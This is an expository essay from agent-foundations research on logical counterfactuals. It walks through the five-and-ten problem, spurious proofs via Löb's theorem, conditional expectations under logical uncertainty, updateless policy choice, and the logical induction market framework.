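# Conditional expectations under logical uncertainty as a replacement for impossible worlds in an agent's counterfactuals

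## Why an agent that knows its own program struggles to ask "what if I acted differently?"

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its available actions. The usual method is to list the actions, work out what would happen if the agent took each one, and take the one with the best result. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, identify the second step as the hard part. A deterministic program in a fixed situation performs exactly one action, so asking what would happen if it performed another means asking about something the program never does. An agent that can read its own program may be able to prove that it never takes that other action. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning agents, have worked on this question since about 2009, usually under the name "logical counterfactuals".

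### A program inside the world it reasons about

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) starts with a case where the question is easy. A person playing a video game is outside the game, so she can treat it as a function from button presses to images and ask what it would output for any sequence of presses. An embedded agent has no such function available, because it is part of the world it wants to affect, and the action it will take is a fact about that world.

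In the simplest formal version, the agent is a program A() that returns an action. The environment is a program U() that runs A() and returns a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is for the agent. Both programs are deterministic. A() has the full source code of both programs. It can contain its own source code through a technique called quining.

Suppose that A() returns a. Then the statement "A() returns b" is false in the way that "91 is prime" is false. Anyone can refute it by running the program on paper, and it would still be false if history had gone differently. So the question "what would U() return if A() returned b?" assumes something logically impossible. Philosophers call a conditional like this a counterpossible.

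A designer could avoid the question by giving the agent a function from actions to utilities. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, considers a similar approach, in which the agent asks what each possible policy would earn if it were put in the agent's place. He sets this option aside because he wants to understand agents that can, for instance, deduce that some other part of the world is a copy of themselves. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a designer who has already divided the world into a slot for the agent and everything else has solved most of the agent's problem.

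### Expected utility and the two standard rules

The expected utility of a gamble is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. To compare actions, an agent needs a separate average for each one, and the two best-known rules give different ways to calculate it.

The evidential rule uses conditional probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the usual definition, a ratio:

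P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

The agent supposes that it takes action a, reads off how probable each outcome is given that supposition, and averages:

V(a) = Σ u · P(U() = u | A() = a), summed over the possible utilities u.

It then takes the action with the highest V.

The causal rule uses a diagram of causes and effects in which the agent's action is a single node. To evaluate an action, the agent cuts the arrows that lead into the node, sets the node to that action, and traces the consequences. Anything the action does not cause stays the same.

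The two rules recommend different actions when two identical programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. Under the evidential rule, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, because the copy always does the same thing as the agent. Under the causal rule, the copy cooperates with a fixed probability p whatever the agent does, so cooperating is worth 2p, defecting is worth 2p + 1, and the agent defects.

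Neither rule works well for an agent that knows its own program. If A() returns a and the agent knows it, then P(A() = b) = 0, and the evidential rule requires computing 0/0. The causal rule gives an answer only after someone draws a diagram that represents the action as a single node, although a real action arises from many transistors. Soares and Fallenstein also object that cutting the node from its causes ignores logical connections. Two copies of one program cannot give different outputs, but the causal rule evaluates defection as if they could.

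### The five-and-ten problem

The trouble does not need a copy or an opponent. In the five-and-ten problem an agent may take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it cares only about money. The environment is as simple as an environment can be:

```
U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5
```

An agent that works by logic alone would have no use for probabilities here. It could look for proofs of statements such as "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" and act on what it finds. Demski and Garrabrant give this version:

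```
A():
    search for a long time for a proof of a sentence of the form
      "(if A() = 5 then U() = x) and (if A() = 10 then U() = y)"
      with x and y drawn from 0, 5, 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

If the proof search runs for long enough, the agent always takes the $5. This is surprising because the agent takes the $10 by default and gives it up only if it finds a proof that the $5 is better. Since the $5 is not better, one would expect the search to fail.

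The difficulty comes from the word "if". In formal logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, whatever Y is. So if A() returns 5, the sentence "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" is true, and it remains true if we replace 0 with 10 or a million. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, remarks that in a deterministic universe it is true that a different choice would have made Santa appear. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole policy in advance.) Such sentences are harmless as long as the agent proves them only after it has chosen, but Löb's theorem lets it prove one beforehand.

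### Löb's theorem

□P means "P is provable" in some formal system T that is strong enough for arithmetic. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb published the theorem that if T can prove that □P implies P, then T can prove P.

If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

Here "T ⊢" means "T proves". The same fact holds inside the system, where it reads □(□P → P) → □P.

Löb's theorem answered Leon Henkin's question about whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable, by showing that it is. An essay in Inference explains why the general result surprises people. If the axioms of arithmetic are sound, everything provable is true, so every sentence of the form □P → P is true. Yet the system can prove such a sentence only if it can prove P itself.

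The proof uses three properties of provability, which the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* traces to Hilbert, Bernays and Löb. First, if T proves X, then T proves □X. Second, T proves that □(X → Y) and □X together imply □Y. Third, T proves □X → □□X. Suppose T proves □P → P. By a standard construction, there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P. From L → (□L → P), the first two properties yield □L → (□□L → □P). Since □L implies □□L by the third property, this simplifies to □L → □P. Together with the assumption □P → P, this gives □L → P, which T proves equivalent to L. So T proves L, which means it also proves □L, and therefore P.

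### How the agent proves its way to the $5

Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The second half looks absurd, but P can be derived as follows.

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then the agent's search will come upon a proof with x = 5 and y = 0 (or some other proof with x > y), so A() returns 5.
3. By the text of U(), the environment then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
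4. Since A() returns 5, the statement "A() = 10" is false, which makes the second half of P true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. Steps 2 to 4 used nothing except the texts of A() and U(), which the formal system can inspect too, so the system proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

P is true and its proof is valid, but P is true because the agent acted on it. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. The more general term, for any kind of agent, is a spurious counterfactual. This is a false-looking belief about what an action would lead to, and it is never corrected because the agent never takes that action. More thinking does not help the agent, because that is how it found the proof.

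Step 2 assumes that the search will find whatever is provable, which is strictly true only if the search has no limit. Real searches have limits, but these may not protect the agent, because Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and time.

The agent's design is partly to blame. The agent returns 5 when it finds a proof and 10 otherwise; if the two were swapped, the same reasoning would lead it to take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge this and try a fairer agent, which looks for any proofs about what its actions earn, shortest first, and takes the better action. This agent does well in the plain five-and-ten problem because the genuine proofs are very short. But spurious proofs are short too, and they hardly grow when the environment gets harder to predict.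 If U() is replaced by a program that behaves identically but is harder to analyse, the agent finds the spurious proof first.

Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, had already built a case of this kind. His agent receives a proof from a separate program instead of searching for one, checks that the proof is valid, and acts on it if it shows some action to be best. The separate program looks for a proof of one statement, that action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields at most 5, although the alternative actually yields 10. If the statement is provable, the program finds the proof, the agent accepts it and takes action 1, and the statement comes out true. By Löb's theorem, this conditional is enough to make the statement provable, so the agent does take action 1. An agent that accepts only valid proofs can therefore still be led to a bad action, depending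 on which proofs it receives.

Benson-Tilsen showed more exactly what the agent's choice depends on. His agent considers each action in turn, goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order, and records the first one for which it can prove "if I take this action, I get this utility". At two steps in the Löbian derivation, the agent must infer "I will find that proof before any rival" from "a proof exists", which it can do only if it knows the order of its own search. He proved that if the agent knows this order, its choice depends only on each action's true utility and the utility it checks first for that action.

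His theorem gives odd results when applied to the two notes. If the agent checks "0" first for the $10 note and "5" first for the $5 note, it takes the $5. If it checks "0" first for both, with ties going to the $10, it takes the $10 but has recorded that the $5 note is worth nothing. In both cases the search order determines which note the agent takes, though it should have no bearing on which note is larger.

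The problem also affects some agents that do not maximise. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, compares several designs. An agent that acts once it has proved that its action reaches a fixed goal, say a utility of at least 7, is immune. It relies only on a statement about the action it does take, so the "if" part is true. An agent that compares actions is vulnerable because it needs a statement about an action it will not take. Most realistic agents cannot prove that an action is the best of all, but a weaker comparison is enough to cause the failure. An agent that keeps a fallback option, and departs from it only when it has proved that something else is better, fails in the same way. This caution is natural to build into a machine, and the agent in the derivation above has this design.

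Another possible repair is to discard the vacuous conditionals and keep the serious ones, but when Slepnev wrote about the problem in 2011, nobody could say exactly how the two differ. A commenter on his post proposed discarding any "if X then Y" whose shortest proof relies on X being false. The reply was that a maliciously chosen formal system can make some proofs longer than others and so lead this criterion into Löbian traps too. Slepnev's post instead adopts the chicken rule, under which the agent immediately takes any action it can prove it will not take.

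### What impossible worlds would offer

Philosophers take a more direct approach and specify when a counterpossible is true. On the standard account, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if X had been so, Y would have been so" is true when Y holds in all the possible worlds most similar to ours in which X holds. If X is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the conditional is trivially true. So if A() cannot return 10, "if A() returned 10, U() would return 10" and "if A() returned 10, U() would return 0" are both true. Williamson defends this verdict in *Counterpossibles* and attributes contrary intuitions to a fallible heuristic. He may be right about English, but an agent cannot use conditionals to rank its actions if they are all true.

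*Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) admits impossible worlds alongside possible ones. If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared. The claim that they would have cared is false because they don't care in the nearest impossible worlds where he squares it. Such judgments depend on which worlds count as nearest, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) identifies closeness as the main task for these theories. A designer would have to supply an ordering on which the world where A() returns 10 and U() returns 10 is nearer than the world where A() returns 10 and U() returns 0. This ordering can't be derived from logic, since impossible worlds need not obey logic. One popular constraint puts every possible world nearer than any impossible one, but it doesn't rank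 these two worlds because both are impossible.

### Uncertainty about what logic has settled

The alternative is to ask what the agent should expect instead of what is true. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that logic already settles. For example, the definition of pi fixes its decimal digit at position 10^100, but nobody has computed that digit, so a sensible person who had to bet would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of one tenth.

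Ordinary probability theory cannot represent the uncertainty behind that bet, because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. As Demski and Garrabrant note, an agent that met this standard and knew its own program would also know its own action, so the evidential rule would again give 0/0. But an agent that has not finished computing is uncertain about the output of A() in the same way that the bettor is uncertain about the digit of pi. It can give "A() = 5" and "A() = 10" each a probability above zero, so both ratios are defined.

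Under this proposal, while the agent is still uncertain what its own program will output, it calculates the expected utility conditional on the program outputting each possible action, then takes the action with the highest conditional expected utility.

The designer must supply probabilities for logical statements instead of describing and ranking impossible worlds. Logical inductors, a kind of betting market in mathematical sentences, are one candidate for producing these probabilities. Benson-Tilsen ended his study of the proof-searching agents by suggesting that a theory of logical uncertainty might give a coherent way to reason about a computation doing something other than what it does. Demski and Garrabrant are more guarded, because an agent that isn't logically omniscient can still come to know its own action before it acts, and nothing in the proposal so far prevents this.

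## Writing the decision rule as a conditional expectation

An agent that follows this proposal returns the action a with the highest value of

E[U | "A() = a"] = Σ u · P("U() = u" and "A() = a") / P("A() = a"),

summed over the possible utilities u. This is the evidential rule with P extended to sentences about what a program returns, as the quotation marks indicate.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent facing the $5 and $10 notes has studied the two programs for a while but has not finished. It gives the four combinations of action and payoff these probabilities:

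| | U() = 5 | U() = 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A() = 5 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| A() = 10 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Three of the four combinations are logically impossible, because each program returns only one value. The agent does not yet know which three. It even gives 5% to the two mismatched combinations, because it is not quite sure that it has read U() correctly. The two conditional expectations are:

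E[U | "A() = 5"] = (5 × 0.38 + 10 × 0.02) / 0.40 = 5.25

E[U | "A() = 10"] = (5 × 0.03 + 10 × 0.57) / 0.60 = 9.75

So the agent takes the $10, and the whole first row of the table turns out to have been impossible.

The agent thought it 60% likely that it would take the $10, but this did not affect its choice, because dividing by the row total removes it. If the totals were 0.10 and 0.90, or any other nonzero numbers, with the same proportions inside each row, the two values would still be 5.25 and 9.75.

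The same table shows why the agent should not use the "if" of formal logic. The sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 10" is false only when the agent takes the $5 and gets 5, so its probability is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. Nearly all of that probability comes from cases in which the agent does not take the $5, where the sentence is vacuously true. Such cases misled the proof-searching agents. The conditional probability of getting 10, given that the agent takes the $5, excludes them and is 0.02 / 0.40 = 0.05.

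### Why the condition is about a program

The proposal goes back to Wei Dai, who asks the reader in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has access to its own source code S and to an input X, which holds all its memories and sensory data, and it must choose an output Y. To choose, it works out what follows if S, given X, returns Y and not some other output Z. It can't settle the choice by simply running S, because the question is what S should be.

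Any program that calls S with input X will then receive Y. So will a program that calls a different subroutine, if that subroutine is logically equivalent to S. A subroutine that returns only the first bit of S's output will change too. Since the algorithm is not logically omniscient, it cannot be certain of all these consequences, and Dai gives the job of estimating them to a "mathematical intuition subroutine". The AI cares about how certain programs run, and one of these may be the physical universe. For each output Y, the mathematical intuition supplies a probability distribution P_Y over the possible execution histories E of those programs. The algorithm returns the Y that maximises

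Σ P_Y(E) · U(E).

Dai left open where P_Y comes from. If P_Y(E) is the probability of E conditional on the sentence "S(X) = Y", his formula becomes the one at the head of this section. He appears to favour this reading. Nate Soares, quoted on LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory*, says that Dai is holding out for "evidential-style conditioning on a logically uncertain distribution". Dai has since explained why logical uncertainty is involved. An agent that conditions on "I make this decision" needs a formal meaning for those words. He expects that treating "I" as a basic term would cause many problems, so he replaces the phrase with a statement that a particular source code outputs a particular action.

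With this wording, the condition also affects the agent's expectations about other parts of the world that depend on the same program. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that matches the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 for cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 for defecting, so the agent cooperates, as it would whenever the chance of a match was above 75%. Soares and Fallenstein present the case as a difficulty for methods that use a diagram of logical dependencies, because someone must work out how to draw the link between an algorithm and another that only sometimes matches it. The conditional rule needs only the 80% probability, although the agent's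 beliefs have to supply it.

Treating one's own action as a sentence with a probability departs from Leonard Savage's classical framework, in which probabilities attach to states of the world and not to acts. In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) argue against that framework on the grounds that an agent should be able to represent every proposition it can entertain, including those about itself, and should exclude events it considers impossible. The conditional rule fits both requirements while the agent is undecided. Once the agent is certain of its action, the second requirement excludes the alternatives the agent wanted to compare.

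Kocurek points out in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that "my algorithm outputs a" is ambiguous. If "my algorithm" names the particular program the agent runs, the statement is mathematically impossible whenever it is false. If it means "whichever program I run", the statement could have been true even when it is false, because the agent could have run a different program. Kocurek is writing about functional decision theory, a rival approach that also considers what the agent's algorithm outputs but evaluates it with counterfactuals. He argues that humans rarely need the first reading, because they cannot inspect their own decision procedure. An artificial agent may be certain of its source code, and then it does have to deal with the impossible statements. In the formula above, A() names one fixed program text, so the rule uses the first reading, which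 is the harder one to handle.

### What to condition on after an observation

Most agents observe something before they act. Let A(o) be what the program returns on observation o. The expectation could then be conditioned on the bare action a, the statement "A(o) = a", the material conditional "if o then a", or a whole policy that fixes an action for every possible observation.

If the agent has already updated on o, the first three are equivalent, because the agent is certain of o and so learning "if o then a" gives it the same information as learning a. They differ for an updateless agent, which judges its options by an earlier state of belief in which o was still uncertain.

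Demski's *The Happy Dance Problem*, which credits the main ideas to Garrabrant, shows how much the choice matters. An agent may receive some money. If it does, it can do a happy dance, which it finds embarrassing. The outcomes are worth $0 for no money, $1,000 for money without a dance, and $900 for money with a dance. Beforehand, the agent assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, respectively. Dancing gains the agent nothing, so it should not dance.

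Suppose the agent conditions on "if I get the money, I dance". This rules out getting the money without dancing and leaves a total probability of 0.9. The probability of getting the money and dancing rises to 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.444, so the policy appears to be worth $400. Conditioning on "if I get the money, I don't dance" rules out a larger share, 0.4, and leaves 0.6. The probability of getting the money falls to 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.167, so this policy appears to be worth $166.66. The agent therefore decides to dance.

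The material conditional is true in every case where no money arrives, so conditioning on it removes only cases with money. It removes more of them when the agent considers the action it had thought unlikely. Refusing to dance then looks like evidence against getting the money. Conditioning on the action alone gives an even worse result here. The agent dances only when it has money, so it expects $900 conditional on dancing, while not dancing still looks worth $166.66.

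An earlier post, *Conditioning on Conditionals*, tries to fix this by changing the probability of the action given the observation. It looks for a new distribution Q that stays as close as possible to P while making Q(a | o) equal to 1. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i)).

The divergence is not symmetric, and D(P‖Q) is infinite if Q gives zero probability to an outcome that P allows, so one has to approach the constraint as a limit. The choice of direction and limit can affect the answer. Suppose there are two equally likely observations and, independently, two equally likely actions, and the agent considers taking action 1 after observation 1. If one minimises D(Q‖P), or minimises D(P‖Q) while the probability of "observation 1 and action 2" shrinks to zero, the three remaining combinations each get probability 1/3. The probability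 of observation 1 then falls from 1/2 to 1/3, as it would under the material conditional. If one minimises D(P‖Q) while Q(a | o) rises to 1, observation 1 keeps its probability of 1/2. The post prefers this last version, on the ground that a choice of action should not change the probability of what the agent saw.

This version solves the Happy Dance problem. The money keeps its probability of 0.5, so dancing is worth $450 and not dancing $500. But it fails in Newcomb's problem with a transparent box, where a reliable predictor puts a large sum in the box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the full box, will take it and leave a smaller sum beside it. Leaving the small sum lowers the agent's payoff, as dancing does, but agents disposed to leave it are the ones who find the box full. A method that never changes the probability of an observation cannot account for this. The post suggests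 that the agent could condition on the behaviour of both its real self and the predictor's copy, but describes this as unsatisfying because the agent would have to know in advance where all its copies are.

Demski's solution is to condition on what the agent's code would do on a given input. In the present notation, the sentence is "A(money) = dance". Unlike the material conditional, it can be true or false in a world where the money never arrives. The cases without money therefore divide into those where the program would have danced and those where it would not. Here is one division that fits the original problem, and another that fits a predictor who favours dancers:

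| | A(money) = dance | A(money) = no dance |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| No money, Happy Dance | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| No money, with the predictor | 0.05 | 0.45 |

In the Happy Dance row, the program's disposition is independent of the money, so conditioning on either disposition leaves the probability of money at 0.5. The agent compares $450 for dancing with $500 for not dancing, and does not dance. With the predictor, conditioning on "A(money) = dance" raises the probability of money to 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.889, for an expected value of $800. Conditioning on "A(money) = no dance" lowers it to 0.10 / 0.55 = 0.182, for an expected value of about $182, so the agent should dance. The probabilities of money and of actual dances are the same in both problems, so no rule that uses only those probabilities could get both right.

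The program's output is therefore the best of the four conditions for a single decision, but the agent now also needs beliefs about how "A(money) = dance" correlates with the arrival of money. Demski concedes that where these beliefs come from is still almost as mysterious as where a ready-made list of each policy's consequences would come from.

One reader objected that the Happy Dance problem is unfair because an updateless agent would never dance and so should not expect to. Demski agreed that this was a serious issue. He answered that an agent with a fixed earlier belief state might be badly wrong about itself, but he did not find that answer very satisfying. He also noted that better self-knowledge need not make the material conditional work. If the agent is nearly certain that it will dance, ruling out dancing rules out nearly all the cases with money, so it dances and its belief comes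 true. A belief that it will not dance confirms itself in the same way. The agent or its designer could choose the better of the two self-confirming beliefs, but that would require using something more than the probabilities of actions and outcomes, which was Demski's original point.

### Conditioning on a whole policy

Choosing one output at a time can still fail when several outputs have to agree. *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They then simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ.

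Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent gives probability p to "A(tails) = 20", regardless of its answer after heads. The expected payoff is then 20p for answering $20 and 10(1 − p) for answering $10, so the agent answers $10 if p is below one third. If it were certain that its two answers matched, it would answer $20. Its success therefore depends on whether its beliefs happen to connect the two answers.

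Dai noticed this problem and changed the theory so that the agent chooses a whole policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised rule as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

summed over the possible execution histories E. Here f is a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, and M(f, E) is the probability that the mathematical intuition gives to E if the agent implements f. The agent finds the best mapping f* before it looks at its input, and then returns f*(X). In the coin example, the policy of always answering $20 is worth $20, always answering $10 is worth $10, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing. The agent asks for $20 whatever it believed about itself beforehand. The price is a much longer list of options: with two actions and n possible observations, there are 2^n policies to compare.

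### Whether there is a fact about what would have happened

In their 2015 paper, Soares and Fallenstein considered an agent that conditions on "A() = a" and doubted that this would be enough. Besides noting the division by zero, they asked which laws of logic fail when a deterministic algorithm outputs something it does not output, and how that failure affects other algorithms. They were not sure these questions were meaningful. They thought a theory of logical uncertainty might help, but no satisfactory one existed at the time.

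Jessica Taylor, another researcher in agent foundations, has described a view she calls counterfactual nonrealism, on which their question needs no answer. It holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, only the actions the agent takes and the observations it receives. Several actions seem possible when the agent chooses because it does not yet know which one it will take. It can reason with this uncertainty without describing a logically impossible world.

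The philosopher Dorothy Edgington defended a closely related view in her 2007 presidential address to the Aristotelian Society. She argued that conditional judgements, including counterfactual ones, are judgements about one thing on the supposition of another, not statements of fact. She thought the strongest evidence for this was the way people handle uncertain conditionals.

Taylor's *Subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism* uses material conditionals. The agent considers what its decision implies according to its beliefs. Demski replied that conditional probabilities suit nonrealism better, and cited the Happy Dance problem. Taylor answered that an agent deciding whether to dance should already have updated on the money, in which case the material conditional causes no problem. Her answer is correct for agents that update on what they see, but it does not help an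 updateless agent.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski separates two ideas that he thinks Taylor combines. According to the "subjective" theory, a wide range of counterfactual beliefs can be reasonable, and theorists should look only for rules that keep them coherent. Probability theory progressed this way, by settling on rules such as P(not X) = 1 − P(X) without first saying how probable everything really is. According to the "inferential" theory, an agent should reason about the consequences of an action exactly as it would reason about new information. Only the inferential theory requires conditional expectations, so a nonrealist, who denies that there are counterfactual facts, could still value actions by other numbers.

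### What the rule gains and what it costs

The rule does not require the designer to order impossible worlds. Kocurek lists the main alternatives in philosophy, which rank impossible worlds by similarity, extend causal models to facts that could not have been otherwise, or reinterpret the words in the impossible supposition. He suspects that no single ordering or graph works in every case and suggests building them for particular applications. *Operationalizing FDT*, which tries to make functional decision theory precise, compares simple conditioning with three other procedures, which cut the action's links to its logical causes, discard the facts that depend on the action, or do both. Unlike simple conditioning, all three require a graph of which logical facts depend on which.

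Conditioning also keeps the agent's probabilities coherent. Kocurek discusses Wolfgang Schwarz's worry about supposing a contradiction such as "X and not X". If the supposition gets probability 1, then X and "not X" each seem to get probability 1, although their probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek thinks a careful choice of logical symbols can avoid this. The conditional rule avoids it without that choice if the agent's probabilities are already coherent and the condition has a probability above zero, because conditioning only rescales the probabilities of the cases where the condition holds so that they add up to 1.

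Another advantage is that the same sum accounts for doubts about both logic and the physical world. Suppose the agent in the worked example also gives a one-in-five chance, whatever it does, that the $10 note is a forgery and will bring it nothing. The value of taking the note falls from 9.75 to 0.8 × 9.75 = 7.80, which still beats 5.25. Dai gives an example in which choosing outputs reproduces ordinary probabilistic learning. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent earns a score for its prediction before each draw. The program with the best average score returns the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. It predicts 5/10 at first and 4/9 after a red ball is drawn, although the decision theory has no separate updating step. However, Dai was cautious about treating the two kinds of doubt alike, and called expected utility a temporary placeholder for the right treatment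 of mathematical uncertainty.

Experience can also correct conditional probabilities. Kocurek repeats Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's point that there are methods for discovering causal structure from data, but none for discovering which counterpossibles hold. An agent that faces similar choices many times can check how often an action was followed by the payoff it expected, although this check does not catch spurious counterfactuals.

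Taylor identifies a kind of relativism as a drawback. An action that is still open for one judge may be settled for another who has computed more. In the worked example, the agent values the $5 note at 5.25 while it deliberates. An observer who has already run the program knows that A() returns 10, gives "A() = 5" probability zero, and so cannot assign the $5 note a value. This makes it hard for one agent to say whether another chose well. One could judge by the probabilities the agent had when it chose, but by that standard an agent that takes the $5 because of a spurious counterfactual has also chosen well.

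Some counterpossible judgements seem more stable than this. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, which is roughly the claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. People can imagine how the internet's cryptography would fail if P = NP were true, and Soares and Fallenstein note that this judgement seems to remain valid even after a proof that P ≠ NP. Under the conditional rule, the judgement would lose its value once the agent accepted the proof. Taylor now prefers an account on which an agent that acted differently would have had different source code, partly because she believes it avoids this relativism.

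## Choosing the probabilities over logical facts

The probabilities in the worked example for the two notes were arbitrary. A real agent needs a method that assigns a probability to any sentence about what a program returns, and the method must leave the agent uncertain about its own output while it deliberates.

### Why ordinary probability theory is too strict

The laws of probability require that P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply this to the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A reasoner who obeys the law must therefore be at least as confident in the claim as in 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating the digit.

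The usual defence of these laws is that anyone whose probabilities break them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair by the reasoner's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. But as the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990, a bookmaker can run a Dutch book by knowing a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe. For example, someone who gives each possible digit a probability of 10% will lose to anyone who has looked the digit up.

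The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950. In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed that a reasoner should have to satisfy P(A) ≤ P(B) only once she has proved that A implies B, which leaves open what she should believe before then. In 1983, Daniel Garber treated "A implies B" as another sentence to be uncertain about, but his approach also does not specify what probabilities to assign.

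In 1964 Haim Gaifman worked out what it means for probabilities on logical sentences to be coherent. Coherent probabilities describe the beliefs a reasoner should reach with unlimited time. In 2012 Demski gave a computable way to approach them. His prior builds a theory by drawing sentences at random, with short ones more likely, and keeping each sentence that is consistent with those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the finished theory contains it. A program finds inconsistencies only gradually, and its estimates improve as it finds more of them. The estimates become coherent in the limit but are not guaranteed to be sensible before then.

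Demski's construction can be adapted to false suppositions. The adapted version puts the supposition into the theory first, then draws sentences at random and keeps each one that is true of the ordinary whole numbers and does not contradict the theory so far. The result is a complete theory, similar to an impossible world, in which the supposition holds alongside many simple truths. No program can list all the truths about whole numbers, so a workable version would have to use a set of axioms instead. It is only a conjecture that the resulting probabilities would match sensible judgements about what follows from what.

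### A market in logical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the idea of the Dutch book but limit the bookmaker's computing power. They treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false, so a reasoner who gives the sentence a probability of 0.6 will buy or sell a share for 60 cents. The reasoner posts new prices P_n on each day n = 1, 2, 3, ….

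A deductive process determines which shares pay. It is a program that publishes a finite list of sentences each day and never withdraws any. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA, the usual axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

A "world" in this framework is any assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly and makes every sentence on that day's list true. Many plausible worlds are logically impossible. For example, if A() returns 5, some worlds in which it returns 10 remain plausible until the deductive process rules that out. The framework therefore still uses impossible worlds, but it doesn't rank them. It uses them only to determine what a bettor's holdings might still turn out to be worth.

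The bettors are programs called traders. On day n a trader outputs a strategy, which states how many shares of which sentences it will buy or sell as a function of the prices up to and including day n. It must produce the strategy in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The amounts must also vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price never causes a jump in the order.

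To judge a trader, one adds up its cash and shares in every plausible world on every day. If T_i is its trade on day i and W(T_i) is the value of that trade in world W, these totals form the set

{ W(T_1 + … + T_n) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n }.

The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound, so the trader risks a finite amount and can gain without limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

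### Following one trade

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a trader that knows some arithmetic and distrusts the market's confidence in Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It places these orders:

| Sentence | Price | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 90 cents | buy 4 shares |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | 5 cents | sell 3 shares |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | sell 1 share |

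The purchase costs $3.60 and the sales bring in $1.13, so the trader pays a net $2.47. If the deductive process has not yet published anything about these sentences, the worst plausible world is one where 1 + 1 ≠ 2 and Goldbach's conjecture is true. The trader's four shares are then worthless and it owes $4 on the shares it sold, so it is down $6.47.

Later, the process publishes "1 + 1 = 2". The four shares are now worth $4, and the trader owes nothing on the three it sold. The remaining plausible worlds can differ only over Goldbach's conjecture. The trader is up 53 cents if the conjecture is true and $1.53 if it is false.

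A trader exploits the market by profiting repeatedly from a persistent mistake, rather than by making a single such gain. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day, risking 50 cents a day until the proof appeared and gaining 50 cents a day afterward.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose PA proves "X or Y" but proves neither X nor Y. Ten shares of X at 20 cents and ten of Y at 30 cents cost $5. Once the process publishes "X or Y", the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world. Market prices must therefore reflect the logical relations between sentences, including sentences that PA never settles.

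### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues showed that logical inductors exist by writing an algorithm that computes one. The main difficulty is circularity, because the traders respond to today's prices and today's prices have to account for those responses. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at any other price would make money at every price the market could post. The continuity requirement excludes this trader, because a trader that buys at low prices and sells at high prices must do neither at some price in between.

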